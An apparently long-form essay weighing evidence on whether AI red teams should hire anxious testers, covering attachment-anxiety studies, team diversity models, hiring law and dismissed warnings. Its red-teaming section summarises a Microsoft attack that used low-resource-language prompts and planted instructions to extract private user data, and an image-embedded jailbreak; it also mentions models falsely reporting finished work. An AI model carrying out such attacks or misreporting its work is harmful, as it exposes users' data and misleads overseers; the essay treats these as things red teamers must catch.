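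Ein-Dor, Perry-Paldi and Hirschberger (2017), in *Friend or foe?*, did calculate d′. Participants had to decide quickly whether to shoot at people, who were either militants holding a gun or innocent people holding a Coca-Cola bottle, a black wallet or a black mobile phone. People high in attachment anxiety were better at telling the two groups apart. Dolan (2017), in *Study finds anxious people make accurate shooting decisions*, quotes Ein-Dor as saying that such people "are usually stressed and over-reacting", which would lead one to expect them to shoot many innocent people.

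This result is the hardest to explain away of those supporting the sentinel claim, because being quick to shoot at everyone would not raise d′. However, participants were making instant judgements about a familiar object, and they didn't have to notice the danger unprompted, because they had to decide whether to shoot on every trial.

### Lozano's replication

Ein-Dor was involved in every favourable result described so far, so an independent test was useful. Lozano, who ran one, was not obviously hostile to the idea, since her doctoral supervisor, R. Chris Fraley, had found with colleagues in 2006 that people high in attachment anxiety were more accurate than others at perceiving facial expressions.

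Lozano recruited 254 adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and published the basic analysis plan in advance. Participants filled in questionnaires about attachment and anxiety, then watched 20 people each tell a one-minute story and judged whether each person was lying. Half of the stories were lies.

The more anxious participants called more of the speakers liars but were no better at telling lies from truths. The estimated false-alarm rate rose from 59% for people one standard deviation below the average in attachment anxiety to 65% for people one standard deviation above it. Lozano's model implies that the hit rate also rose, from about 57% to 65%, but someone who ignored the videos and said "lie" 65% of the time would have caught just as many lies as the more anxious group. Lozano concludes that psychologists should revise or abandon social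 defense theory.

That goes too far, because participants averaged 9.9 correct answers out of 20, about what they would have got by guessing. Most people in most studies struggle to tell truth from lies, but it is difficult to show that one group is more skilled when participants overall do no better than chance. They also earned only $2 an hour, and some may not have concentrated much.

The study is still informative about these particular videos. If anxious people had noticed signs that everyone else missed, they could have scored above chance even though the average person did not. The margin of error allows an advantage of at most about 0.1 in d′ for each standard deviation of attachment anxiety. But if the stories contained no usable signs of lying, even an excellent sentinel could not have done better than chance.

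The finding about the threshold is also less certain than it looks. Lozano's main model implies a small correlation, about 0.06, between attachment anxiety and calling a speaker a liar. A table of simple correlations in the same dissertation lists it as zero, with a margin of error too narrow to include 0.06. Until someone reconciles the two figures, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the difference between 59% and 65%.

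In a study by Wu and colleagues, 173 students listened to people describe a trip to a city, which half of the speakers had made up. Among students offered a larger reward for judging correctly, those with higher attachment anxiety were less accurate. When less money was at stake, anxious students were more inclined to believe the speaker, the opposite of what Lozano found. Anxiously attached people may therefore not have a fixed threshold for calling something a lie, and those who are suspicious in one setting may be trusting in another.

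Lozano compared the results of five studies statistically and found that they differed far more than chance would explain. About 83% of the variation between them seemed to reflect real differences. The studies differed in country, language, kind of lie and incentives, so the variation has many possible causes. An average of the five would tell an employer little about how an anxious tester would perform in a new setting.

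### Trait anxiety and the threat of a shock

An AI company that wanted worriers on its red team would probably mean people who worry in general, rather than people afraid of losing a partner. Lozano also measured trait anxiety, which did not predict how often people called speakers liars once the analysis included attachment anxiety. The few experiments that focus on trait anxiety are small, and their results do not agree either.

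Psychologists have long reported that people high in trait anxiety find it harder to turn their attention away from threats and tend to see threats in ambiguous or neutral things. Minnick, Pérez-Edgar and Soto (2020), in *A Disruption in the Balance of Attentional Systems*, tested whether anxious people are quicker even when nothing threatening is present. They showed 59 undergraduates a set of coloured squares for a fifth of a second, then another set after a short pause, and asked whether any square had changed colour. The more anxious students answered faster and were just as accurate.

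This is some of the better evidence for watchfulness in ordinary worriers, because the speed did not come with extra mistakes. The students' anxiety scores were in the questionnaire's normal range. But they were looking for changes in coloured squares rather than hazards, and they typically answered in about seven or eight tenths of a second. With sets of ten squares, the task was so hard that people mostly answered "no change", and the researchers left those trials out.

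The anxious students in this study also rated their ability to focus and shift attention lower than other students rated theirs, although their performance showed no deficit. Lozano describes a similar result from a survey of 121 Israeli adolescents, in which those with higher attachment anxiety thought they were poor at spotting lies. A recruiter who asks candidates how observant they are may therefore reject some of the people the company is looking for.

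Achyuthanand, Prasad and Chakrabarty (2023), in *Trait anxiety modulates the detection sensitivity of negative affect in speech*, found that students with higher trait anxiety were less sensitive to fear and disgust in people's voices. Twenty-eight students listened to actors speaking neutral sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", in a happy, neutral, frightened or disgusted voice, with hissing noise in the background. In each session they had to pick out one emotion from the others. A frightened voice is a very direct sign of nearby danger, so the result is evidence against the idea that general worriers make good lookouts. But this was a pilot study, and with so few people, a handful of poor listeners could have produced the difference.

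Achyuthanand and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on anxiety sensitivity, the fear of the bodily sensations of anxiety, such as a racing heart. People high in it were worse at telling abnormal heartbeats from normal ones and raised more false alarms. They seem to have become quick to hear something wrong, rather than expert at judging heartbeats, from listening anxiously to their own hearts.

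State anxiety has clearer effects, perhaps because researchers can switch it on and off. de Voogd, Hagenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, asked 52 people whether a faint striped pattern had flashed on a screen. On half of the trials, the colour of a dot warned them that they might get an electric shock, and on 15% of those trials they did. Under threat, sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.55 to 1.66, and people detected 68% of the patterns, up from 65%. The researchers found no change in the threshold for reporting a pattern.

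Expecting a shock did not change how much evidence participants needed before saying they saw a pattern. The experiment would probably have detected a large change, because it did detect an effect of how common participants expected the pattern to be. They practised with the pattern present 20% of the time before some test blocks and 80% of the time before others. They needed more evidence after practising with rare patterns, when their threshold (c) averaged 0.53, than after practising with common ones, when it averaged 0.20.

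Threat of shock thus seems to do what Ein-Dor thinks attachment anxiety does, improving perception rather than lowering the threshold. The effect is small, at three more patterns in every hundred. The gap in d′ between the expert and the calm reviewer in the earlier example was nine times as large. People responded about 16 milliseconds slower under threat, but the timing means little because everyone had to wait four seconds before answering. The benefit came from the threat rather than from anyone's temperament, so a company would have to make its staff feel threatened to get it.

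Being anxious in the moment also doesn't always go with better judgement. In April 2025, Neuroscience News summarised a virtual-reality study in which people picked flowers and got mild shocks, standing in for bee stings, in some parts of the scene. People who remembered clearly where the bees were had lower anxiety, while those who could not tell the areas apart stayed anxious even in the safe ones. The news site presented this as anxiety impairing people's ability to recognise danger, but not knowing where the bees were could equally have kept people anxious.

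### From smoke to model transcripts

Nobody in these experiments read the output of an AI model, but the students in the smoky room were like red teamers in one respect, since nobody had told them what to look for. A tester checking a chatbot for rude answers might happen to see that it had opened a file it had no reason to open. A person who readily drops a task when something seems odd could be valuable at that moment.

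Smoke gets thicker, so anyone who misses the first wisp will notice it a minute later, but a suspicious line in a transcript does not become more obvious with time, and a tester who scrolls past it may never see it again. Testers also need to know what a command does before it can alarm them, while everyone knows what smoke means. An anxious tester without that knowledge could look at the hazard and worry about something else. The 11.5-second advantage arose while a room was filling with smoke, and there is no reason to think it would grow to days when the evidence arrives over weeks. Achyuthanand and colleagues kept their participants busy for about 90 minutes. A reviewer may read transcripts for months, and these experiments cannot show whether anxious people stay watchful for that long.

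Lies look like a closer match, because a model may report that it finished a job when it did not. However, people in the lie experiments judged only from a voice, or from a face and a voice. A transcript has neither, and a model's false statement need not sound nervous. A reviewer can often check the claim, for example by looking in the log for a test the model reported running. Reviewers who check the log will usually do better than those who rely on good intuition instead.

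Suspicion of an honest speaker was an error in the laboratory, but at work it can be a reason to open the log. Even so, if Lozano is right that anxious reviewers are merely more suspicious, their extra checks may find few false reports. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 reports that a model has written about its own work, and 10 of them are false. If the rates in Lozano's study applied, a more anxious reviewer would question about 60 more reports than a less anxious one, and on average fewer than one of those 60 would be false. Software that picked 60 extra reports at random would do about as well.

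A low threshold is more useful when the reviewer has some skill. The vigilant reviewer in the earlier example found about 3 more hazards than the calm one by flagging 296 more records. A random sample of 296 records the calm reviewer passed would contain only one or two hazards. So a suspicious temperament could help an experienced tester find more hazards but make almost no difference for a beginner.

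It may also matter what people are anxious about. According to Ein-Dor, people high in attachment anxiety are better than others at guessing what their partner is thinking when the relationship is under threat, for instance when the partner is rating an attractive person of the opposite sex. They may be more accurate in that situation because they care intensely about the answer. A tester who feared what a model might do could perhaps become similarly sharp at reading transcripts, but that fear would come from beliefs about AI, which none of these experiments measured.

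For now, the best evidence for early detection concerns attachment anxiety. A general personality test would not identify people with this trait, because neuroticism did not predict who hurried to report the virus. A company that took the evidence at face value would need to ask applicants whether they agree with statements such as "My desire to be very close sometimes scares people away", which Jarrett gives as an example from the questionnaire in the virus study. The company would struggle to explain to applicants what that had to do with testing software, and the smoke experiment would be a weak justification.

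## Who should be on the team

Ein-Dor's case for mixed groups, which goes back to *The Attachment Paradox* (2010), compares them with groups of only secure people. An AI company would also want to know whether a mixed team does better than one of only vigilant people, but there is very little evidence on that.

### One vigilant member or six

After the smoke experiment, outside judges rated how effectively each group of three students had dealt with the danger. Ein-Dor reports that they gave higher ratings to groups whose members differed more in attachment style and to groups high in avoidance, which left the room sooner.

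Live Science's *Your Most Awkward Friends May Save Your Life* reports that 138 students took part, which makes 46 groups of three. It also puts the share of secure people at 50 to 60 percent, with the rest split about evenly between anxious and avoidant. If 20 to 25 percent of the students were anxious and joined groups at random, only about 1% of groups would have had three anxious members. The experiment may well have had no such group, so we can't conclude from the ratings that a mixed group beats an all-anxious one.

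Frankenhuis (2010), in *Did insecure attachment styles evolve for the benefit of the group?*, asked why a group should need a mix of people. If vigilant people notice danger sooner, a group in danger would seem to want as many of them as possible. The smoke experiment partly supports this objection, because more anxious groups noticed the smoke sooner. Ein-Dor's answer is that a group also needs people to act and to organize the others. That matters in a burning building, but a red team usually has days to respond and a manager to organize people.

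The earlier example of calm, vigilant and expert reviewers suggests a different reason to stop at one. Suppose six people read every record and the team raises the alarm if any of them flags it. The result depends heavily on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. At one extreme, their errors are independent, so a hazard that one person misses is no harder than usual for the next to catch. At the other, people with the same skill get the same impression from each record, so six calm reviewers flag only what one of them would, and a vigilant reviewer flags those records and more.

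| Team | Hazards flagged, independent errors | Harmless records flagged, independent errors | Hazards flagged, same impressions | Harmless records flagged, same impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six calm | 99.6% | 50% | 60% | 11% |
| Five calm, one vigilant | 99.9% | 66% | 89% | 40% |
| Six vigilant | Almost 100% | 95% | 89% | 40% |
| Six expert | Almost 100% | 50% | 89% | 11% |

A vigilant member is most useful on a team whose calm members overlook the same hazards, and one is enough. If six calm people all get the same impressions, replacing one of them with a vigilant person raises the hit rate from 60% to 89%, and replacing the other five doesn't raise it further. If their errors are independent, the six already catch nearly everything, and a vigilant colleague mostly adds false alarms.

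Real teams lie somewhere in between, where a second vigilant member might help a little. A company could estimate where its team lies by testing everyone on the same planted faults and checking how often people miss the same ones.

The calculation also holds only if one person's flag is enough for the team to act. If two people must agree first, and everyone gets the same impressions, a team with one vigilant member performs exactly like a team of six calm people, so hiring just one vigilant person makes little sense.

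A company may be able to get the lower threshold without hiring for temperament. In the experiment by de Voogd and colleagues, people needed less evidence to report a pattern after practising on trials in which patterns were common. A manager could try this by training one tester on logs with many faults. Nobody knows how long the effect would last in real work.

How the team works together may matter as well. Kanekar, Neelakantan and Lalkaka (1975), in *Nominal and Real Group Performance in Relation to Manifest Anxiety*, gave anagrams with several solutions to female college students with low or high anxiety scores. Some worked in pairs, while others worked alone and were paired only for comparing results. Anxiety and stress impaired the real pairs' performance relatively more. Anagrams are very different from red teaming, but it would be easy to have testers write down their findings before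 discussing them, which would also help keep their errors independent.

### Mixed teams at ordinary work

Two studies of attachment style have looked at teams doing ordinary work. *The Effects of Attachment Heterogeneity and Team Cohesion on Team Functioning* (Lavy, Bareli and Ein-Dor, 2015) studied 178 students in 52 teams of three to five, who were writing essays, drafting research proposals or preparing presentations for a course. The researchers measured how mixed each team was by subtracting its lowest attachment anxiety score from its highest, and did the same for avoidance. They also asked how cohesive the team was, using statements such as "Members in this group are working well together".

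Across the 40 teams whose grades were available, mixed teams did no better overall. But each extra point of difference in anxiety between the most and least anxious members was associated with a grade about 3.2 points higher in cohesive teams and about 3.2 points lower in teams with low cohesion. For avoidance, each extra point of difference was associated with a grade about 3.5 points higher in cohesive teams and about 6.9 points lower in the others.

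Companies have several reasons to be careful about concluding from this study that they can safely hire a worrier if the team gets on well. The students rated their cohesion partway through the project, so teams whose work was already going well may have felt closer as a result. Larger teams also tend to have a wider gap between their highest and lowest scores because they have more members. And a team of four very anxious students would get the same mixture score, zero, as a team of four very calm ones, so the study cannot distinguish between them.

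In *The Effect of Attachment Diversity on Team Performance*, Reizer, Schechter and Ein-Dor (2020) studied 404 employees, rather than students, in 44 sales teams at a communications company, using performance figures from company records. Differences in anxiety among teammates were more strongly linked to performance in teams that felt less supported by the company. Differences in avoidance seemed to hurt performance in those teams, while stronger support protected against this. In both studies, the effect of mixing people with different attachment styles depended on how the team or the company treated them.

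How a team treats its anxious members might matter because a tester who worries about whether the team likes her has less attention left for the model. Four studies by Rom and Mikulincer, published in 2003 as *Attachment Theory and Group Processes*, linked both attachment anxiety and avoidance to negative thoughts and feelings about groups. Anxious people functioned less well in group tasks, except when the group was highly cohesive. Ein-Dor also warns that anxious members can be needy and intrusive, which can cause conflict.

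*Personality and Team Performance*, a 2006 meta-analysis by Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues, combined results from 106 to 527 teams, depending on the trait. Teams performed better when their members were more agreeable and conscientious on average, and worse when members differed more in these traits. For emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, neither the average nor the spread had a significant effect overall. These results are evidence against the general idea that a mix of personalities is good for a team. A mix might still help teams detect hazards, a benefit that ordinary measures of team performance would probably not capture.

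Research on how diverse teams interact suggests that recruiting a diverse workforce doesn't automatically lead to better decisions, although *Synergy from diversity* (2020) describes a common belief among leaders that it does. For a red team, it makes sense to ask what a new member would find that the existing members don't.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Supporters of diverse teams sometimes cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 and summed up as "diversity trumps ability". If it applied to red teams, a company might do better by picking testers at random than by picking the best ones.

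In the theorem, a problem solver is a procedure that starts from one possible solution and moves to another that is at least as good, until it gets stuck. Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution, that whenever one solver is stuck another can improve on its answer, and that one solver is better on average than any other. They also assume that a second copy of a solver never improves on the first. Under these conditions, a large enough group drawn at random outperforms an equally large group of the best individual solvers.

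The mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Each face stands for one of six solvers, and solver 1 is the best. Rolling the die 50 times chooses the random group, which will almost certainly include all six solvers. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 results chooses the other group, which will almost certainly be all copies of solver 1. The random group always finds the best solution because somebody in it can help whenever another member gets stuck, whereas the copies of solver 1 all get stuck in the same places.

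Thompson objects that this does little more than restate the assumptions. A group that includes the best solver and five others naturally does better than the best solver alone. No employer has an unlimited supply of identical applicants, and people don't duplicate each other's work the way copies of an algorithm do. Ten people painting a house probably wouldn't all paint the same wall, as ten copies of one algorithm would.

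Hong and Page also ran a simulation that looks more like hiring. The solvers search a ring of 2,000 positions for the one with the highest value. Each solver has three step sizes between 1 and 20. A solver tries each step in turn, moves if the new position is better, and stops when none of its steps helps. There are 6,840 possible solvers, and a team of ten chosen at random did better than a team of the ten best individual solvers.

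Thompson reproduced this result. Three of the ten best solvers in one run used steps of 6, 10 and 17, in different orders, so they might get stuck in similar places. But Thompson disputes that diversity explains the random group's success. When she built groups with the greatest possible diversity, as Hong and Page measured it, each did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She thinks the simulation shows the well-known benefits of randomness in algorithms.

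In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues varied how random the values in the simulation were and found that the result depended on this randomness. They warn against reading such models too broadly. Romaniega (2023) goes further and argues that the political theorist Hélène Landemore misstated the theorem and its assumptions in an argument about the wisdom of groups.

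Geller and Misiurewicz's *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023) offers a simpler model that avoids the clones. Both ability and diversity improve a team's chances in this model, and diversity matters even more when the team is defending an organization against attack. Suppose there are 20 possible lines of attack, and each of two defenders covers ten of them, stopping 70% of those attacks. If both cover the same ten, they stop 91% of attacks along those lines and none along the others, which is 45.5% of attacks along a line chosen at random. If they split the 20 between them, they stop 70%. If an attacker uses two lines at once, their chances of stopping both attacks are about 20% and 49%, respectively.

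Even if the two defenders with overlapping skills were perfect at what they did, they would stop only half of the single-line attacks. A model with several dangerous faults presents a similar problem, because the red team needs to find all of them. This is a good argument for recruiting testers with different skills, but it supports recruiting anxious testers only if they look in different places. A tester who applies a lower threshold to the same logs everyone else reads covers no new lines of attack.

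### How AI companies choose red teamers

AI companies mostly choose red teamers for technical skill or subject knowledge. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note that most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the part of a technology company that deals with harmful content and abuse. Such experts may receive credits for using the model, or only prestige, instead of money. In an early project, Anthropic's researchers instead told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". The organizers of the 2023 exercise at DEF CON removed enough technical barriers for children to take part.

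Employees usually understand how the models work, but Gillespie and colleagues doubt that this is enough to identify the risks. Few have training in languages, history, law or ethics, and their companies don't reward them for acquiring it. Such knowledge can also help a team carry out attacks. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, Microsoft's red team wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. The team had to think of using that language as well as know how to exploit the functions.

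Who is on a team also affects what it counts as harmful. Social media companies began with a rule that Gillespie and colleagues quote as "Feel bad? Take it down", so what was removed depended on who reviewed it. Two projects at Google have measured this in AI. For one of them, the DICES dataset (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected safety ratings of conversations between people and a chatbot. More than 100 people in the United States rated each of 350 conversations, and raters in the United States and India judged a further 990. Raters often disagreed about the same conversation, and their disagreements were related to characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity.

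In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind told red teamers which rule to try to make the model break and which demographic group to target, and matched some testers and raters to that group. Raters from the targeted group were more likely than other raters to judge that the model had broken the rules on hate speech or stereotypes about that group.

Both projects studied people's backgrounds, and neither measured anxiety. They show that a company can change its count of unsafe outputs by changing the raters, without changing the model. Anxious raters might also give different ratings, but a difference would be hard to interpret. If a woman calls more sexist replies unsafe than a man does, she may recognize harm that he misses or have a lower threshold. An answer key can settle a disagreement about whether a reply leaked a password, but not one about whether an insult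 is unsafe.

### Hiring by trait or by test

A company that wants better detection could select people for a trait that supposedly goes with it or test detection directly. A fairly generous estimate for the trait approach assumes that the company hires applicants in the top tenth for attachment anxiety, who score about 1.75 standard deviations above average. Lozano's results are consistent with an advantage of at most about 0.1 in d′ per standard deviation, so these recruits would be less than 0.2 better at telling lies from truths. The expert reviewer's advantage over the calm one was 1.0. Anxious people did better in other experiments, but nobody has tested them on model transcripts.

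Unlike a questionnaire about relationships, a direct test would measure each applicant's d′ and threshold. It might use 120 logs, 20 of them with planted faults, which is enough for the expert to get a higher measured d′ than either of the other reviewers more than 95% of the time. The company could consider each applicant's threshold when deciding who should read what.

One objection is that a company can plant only faults it has already thought of, while it most needs people who notice the unexpected. Applicants could also practise for the known faults. The company could partly address this by asking applicants to look for one kind of fault and hiding unrelated hazards in the logs. Each applicant would need several of these hazards, because luck would play a large part in whether they noticed a single one.

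The law is another reason to prefer a direct test. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers with 15 or more workers from asking applicants about disabilities or giving them medical examinations before a job offer. A psychological test can count as a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that a company had broken this law by requiring employees who wanted promotion to take the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. The company said it was interested only in personality. Employers can generally give applicants a questionnaire about ordinary work habits, but giving them a common anxiety questionnaire would be legally risky because clinicians use those too.

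In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally stops employers from asking about an applicant's health before making an offer. They may still ask in some cases, for example to arrange adjustments to an interview or to check that the applicant can do a task essential to the job. An anxiety disorder counts as a disability if it has a substantial and long-term effect on the person's everyday activities. UK data protection law also gives health information special protection.

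Neither country's law lets a calm applicant claim disability discrimination because an employer preferred somebody with an anxiety disorder. The main legal risk comes from asking applicants about their anxiety. Selecting for anxiety could also lead to sex discrimination, because women score higher than men on average in questionnaires about anxiety and neuroticism. If a cut-off score excluded many more men than women, the employer might have to show that the score was relevant to the job. That would be hard to show using the studies of smoke and card games. A test of finding planted faults would be easier to justify because it is very close to the work.

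Recruiting by trait also invites stereotyping. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies may lean unfairly on employees from minorities to make up for a lack of diversity, and that asking marginalized people to explain their own marginalization can become exploitative. A designated worrier could face a similar problem. Colleagues might leave all the worrying to her and attribute her warnings to her personality, since the company hired her for it. Managers might also guess who is anxious from an applicant's sex or manner instead of using a questionnaire.

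People who expect AI to be dangerous are presumably more likely to apply for safety jobs, so some selection happens before an employer chooses anybody. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also works on AI alignment, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers about their views and personalities. Most did not think existing research was on track to solve alignment in time. Such pessimism doesn't show that someone would notice an odd line in a log. The respondents were also volunteers, and the survey did not test how well they found faults.

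If safety teams already attract worried people, another may add little there and do more good on a product team. But many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models because it was fun, so red teams may attract different people. Some organizers let testers choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. This is a reasonable way to protect them, but the most anxious testers may avoid the hazards they fear most.

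### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A company could assign a staff member to argue that danger exists instead of hiring someone inclined to see it. Gillespie and colleagues mention a medieval precedent for red teams, the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to find fault with candidates for sainthood. Anyone can fill this role, which helps an AI company because it doesn't need to know anything about the person's temperament.

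People can act out of character when prompted. In a study by Ein-Dor and colleagues, prompting people to think of self-reliant, asocial responses led them to act in ways that improved their group's chances of survival. This behaviour is avoidant rather than anxious, but the finding weakens the case for recruiting people who behave that way by nature.

Disagreement with colleagues seems harder to fake. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared real dissenters with people asked to play devil's advocate. Real dissenters led others to think of more original ideas than devil's advocates did, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate truly held the opinion. There was also some sign that devil's advocates led people to think up more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had considered the other side and could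 go back to their own.

A tester's sincerity matters less when the tester can produce a fault on demand. Microsoft's red team found that a model which refused a dangerous request in text would often comply when the same request appeared inside an image. Anyone can rerun that attack, so it makes no difference whether the tester was sincerely worried. Sincerity probably matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, such as when a model has behaved strangely twice in ten thousand runs and the team has to decide whether to delay a release.

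Nemeth's results are therefore a reason to keep people who really disagree, whatever their temperament. That includes a calm engineer who thinks the tests are inadequate, but not an anxious employee who shares the general view that the model is safe, even if she worries about everything else. If a company hires someone specifically to be the worried one, colleagues may come to see even her sincere objections as part of the job.

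### Six places to fill

Suppose a company has six places on its red team and a few hundred applicants. The approaches discussed above would fill them quite differently.

| Approach | Who gets the six places | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common practice | Specialists in security and harmful content | Similar training, so probably similar blind spots |
| Highest anxiety scores | Six people who worry about rejection | Many false alarms, no proven skill |
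| One sentinel | Five ordinary testers and one vigilant person | Colleagues may not act on a lone warning |
| Varied backgrounds | People from different countries, jobs and communities | May all need the same amount of evidence |
| Assigned dissent | Six ordinary testers who take turns as devil's advocate | Colleagues may not take the arguments seriously |
| Highest test scores | The six who did best on planted faults | May all find the same faults |

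Hiring the six best performers seems the safest of these options, but they may find many of the same faults. This weakness is fairly easy to fix. Suppose the best applicant, Anna, finds 14 of the 20 planted faults. Ben finds 13, but Anna found 12 of those too, so together they find 15. Carla finds only 9, but 5 of those are faults Anna missed, so she and Anna together find 19. The company should take Carla second, even though Ben did better on his own. It can then fill each remaining place with the applicant who finds the most faults that the team still misses.

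The company also has to count false alarms, because otherwise an applicant who flagged all 120 logs would look like the perfect colleague for Anna. Asking applicants to explain what is wrong with each log they flag would expose most of those who flag indiscriminately. With only 20 faults, some of Carla's advantage could be luck, so the company would be wise to give the leading applicants a second set of logs before making an offer.

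This method gives a vigilant applicant a fair chance. If Carla finds what Anna misses, she gets the job, whether she found it because she can't leave a faint anomaly alone or because she speaks Tagalog or used to work in a hospital. The tests should include faults that take that sort of knowledge to find, or the company will end up with six people who are good at little besides reading logs.

The company would need to repeat the exercise with new faults from time to time. People who work together pick up one another's habits, and after a year Anna and Carla may be missing the same things.

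## Are anxious people's warnings dismissed more often?

Suppose Carla gets the job and reports an odd line in a log, but her manager releases the model anyway. He may have discounted the report because her last nine came to nothing, or because he thinks she worries too much or is too junior to judge. Or he may believe her but have decided that the problem doesn't justify a delay. Carla may feel equally ignored in each case, but the manager is prejudiced only if he gives her report less weight because of her nerves or her rank.

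The time and resources needed to act on a warning are a reason to do nothing about it, but they matter just as much when the speaker is calm. To show that anxiety itself gets colleagues' warnings dismissed more often, researchers would have to vary only how anxious the speaker seems, keeping the evidence, the speaker's track record, and the time and resources needed the same.

Fairly discounting someone's warnings because of a poor track record can look a lot like prejudice. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, about 5% of the calm reviewer's flags were right, compared with about 2% of the vigilant reviewer's. A manager who knows this can reasonably give less weight to a flag from the vigilant reviewer if it comes without evidence. But if she attaches the flagged record and he reads it, he can judge the evidence himself, and her threshold for flagging should no longer matter.

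No study appears to have compared how people treat equally good hazard warnings from anxious and calm colleagues. The closest experiments come from medicine, where a patient's report of chest pain is also a kind of warning.

### Chest pain from a worried patient

Birdwell and colleagues (1993), in *Evaluating chest pain*, randomly divided 44 doctors into three groups. One group watched a video of an actress playing a patient with chest pain in a businesslike manner. Another watched her perform the same script in a histrionic manner, and the third read a transcript. Half of the doctors who saw the businesslike patient suspected a heart problem, compared with 13% of those who saw the histrionic one.

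All the doctors then saw the same laboratory results, and the two video groups no longer differed significantly in how likely they thought heart disease was. Yet 93% of the doctors who had seen the businesslike patient wanted further heart tests, compared with 53% of those who had seen the histrionic one. Many doctors apparently accepted the risk but still did less about it. Similarly, a manager could agree with a worried tester about the probability of a fault and then give her report low priority.

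Each group had only about 15 doctors, so the true difference could be much smaller. A histrionic manner also differs from anxiety, since many anxious people are quiet.

Other studies have looked at what happens when doctors know about a patient's mental illness. Doctors may attribute physical symptoms to the illness, which is known as diagnostic overshadowing. *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions* (Liberati, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies of diagnosis. Fifteen could separate errors by health services from patients' delays in seeking help, and 14 of those found more errors for people with mental health conditions. Only three of the 15 reported results for anxiety on its own.

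In one of the three, 60 nurses read about a man who might be having a heart attack. On average, they put the probability of a heart attack at 50.6% when the description mentioned no psychiatric medication, 49.5% when he took medication for anxiety and 35.0% when he took medication for schizophrenia. The anxiety label made almost no difference in this study, which is the closest thing to a direct test of its effect. However, with about 20 nurses in each group, the margin of error for that comparison is roughly 15 percentage points, so the study could have missed quite a large effect.

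Another of the three studies used records of 44,473 hospital stays for heart attacks in the United States. Emergency departments had apparently missed the heart attack at an earlier visit in 1.9% of patients with anxiety, compared with 1.2% of patients without it. But the researchers counted any visit for unexplained chest pain or breathlessness in the previous 30 days as a miss. Anxious patients may go to hospital sooner, when there is less for a doctor to find, which would raise their rate of apparent misses even if doctors treated everybody alike. The remaining study found that patients with anxiety were diagnosed with high blood pressure slightly more slowly than others.

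Some warnings may be dismissed because colleagues dislike the person giving them. Yamauchi, Shiga and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of psychiatric or social backgrounds on clinical decision making*, gave 207 junior doctors in Japan descriptions of eight patients. They added a history of schizophrenia to some descriptions and told the doctors that some other patients received free care, often with frequent visits. The doctors made more mistakes when a patient had a history of schizophrenia. They also liked patients less when given either kind of information, and doctors who liked a patient less tended to spend fewer medical resources on them. If the same happens in offices, colleagues who find a tester tiresome because she keeps pressing her point could dismiss her warnings, whether or not they think of her as anxious.

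Software can make similar mistakes. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model's accuracy differed between male and female patients in 11 of the heart cases, and in four of those it was more likely to attribute the woman's symptoms to anxiety or panic. A company that uses a language model to sort its incident reports would benefit from checking for this bias.

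### Sounding sure and sounding upset

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly varied how confident or emotional a speaker seems. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose, while the other's were more extreme and overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and two of the experiments showed that they took confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

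Hesitant language has a similar effect. In a 1978 experiment, Bonnie Erickson and colleagues gave people the same courtroom testimony with or without hedges, hesitations and overly polite phrases. People found the witness less credible when the testimony included these features. A tester who opens a report with "this is probably nothing, but" may make her manager more likely to dismiss it.

Listeners are less impressed by confidence once they learn that it was misplaced. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, people at first found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing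 earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. In later experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, once people had evidence of how well two witnesses' confidence matched their accuracy, they relied on that rather than on confidence alone to choose between them.

These results could work for or against an anxious person. If she warns of serious faults that she considers 20% likely, and about one in five turns out to be real, colleagues who keep track should come to trust her. If she sounds certain about every oddity, her mistakes will damage her credibility more than they would a hesitant colleague's. None of these experiments measured anxiety, and an anxious speaker may sound very sure.

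There is some evidence that calling a person emotional weakens their case. In *Words Like Weapons*, Frasca and colleagues (2023) asked 86 people to read about a disagreement in which one character told another to "calm down". Readers thought the second character's argument was less legitimate when that character was a woman than when the character was a man. A study of 126 people, in which the text called the character emotional, found the same. But the researchers could not reproduce the result when 251 people watched such disagreements on video. They suggest that these labels may do more harm in writing, which is how many red teamers report what they find.

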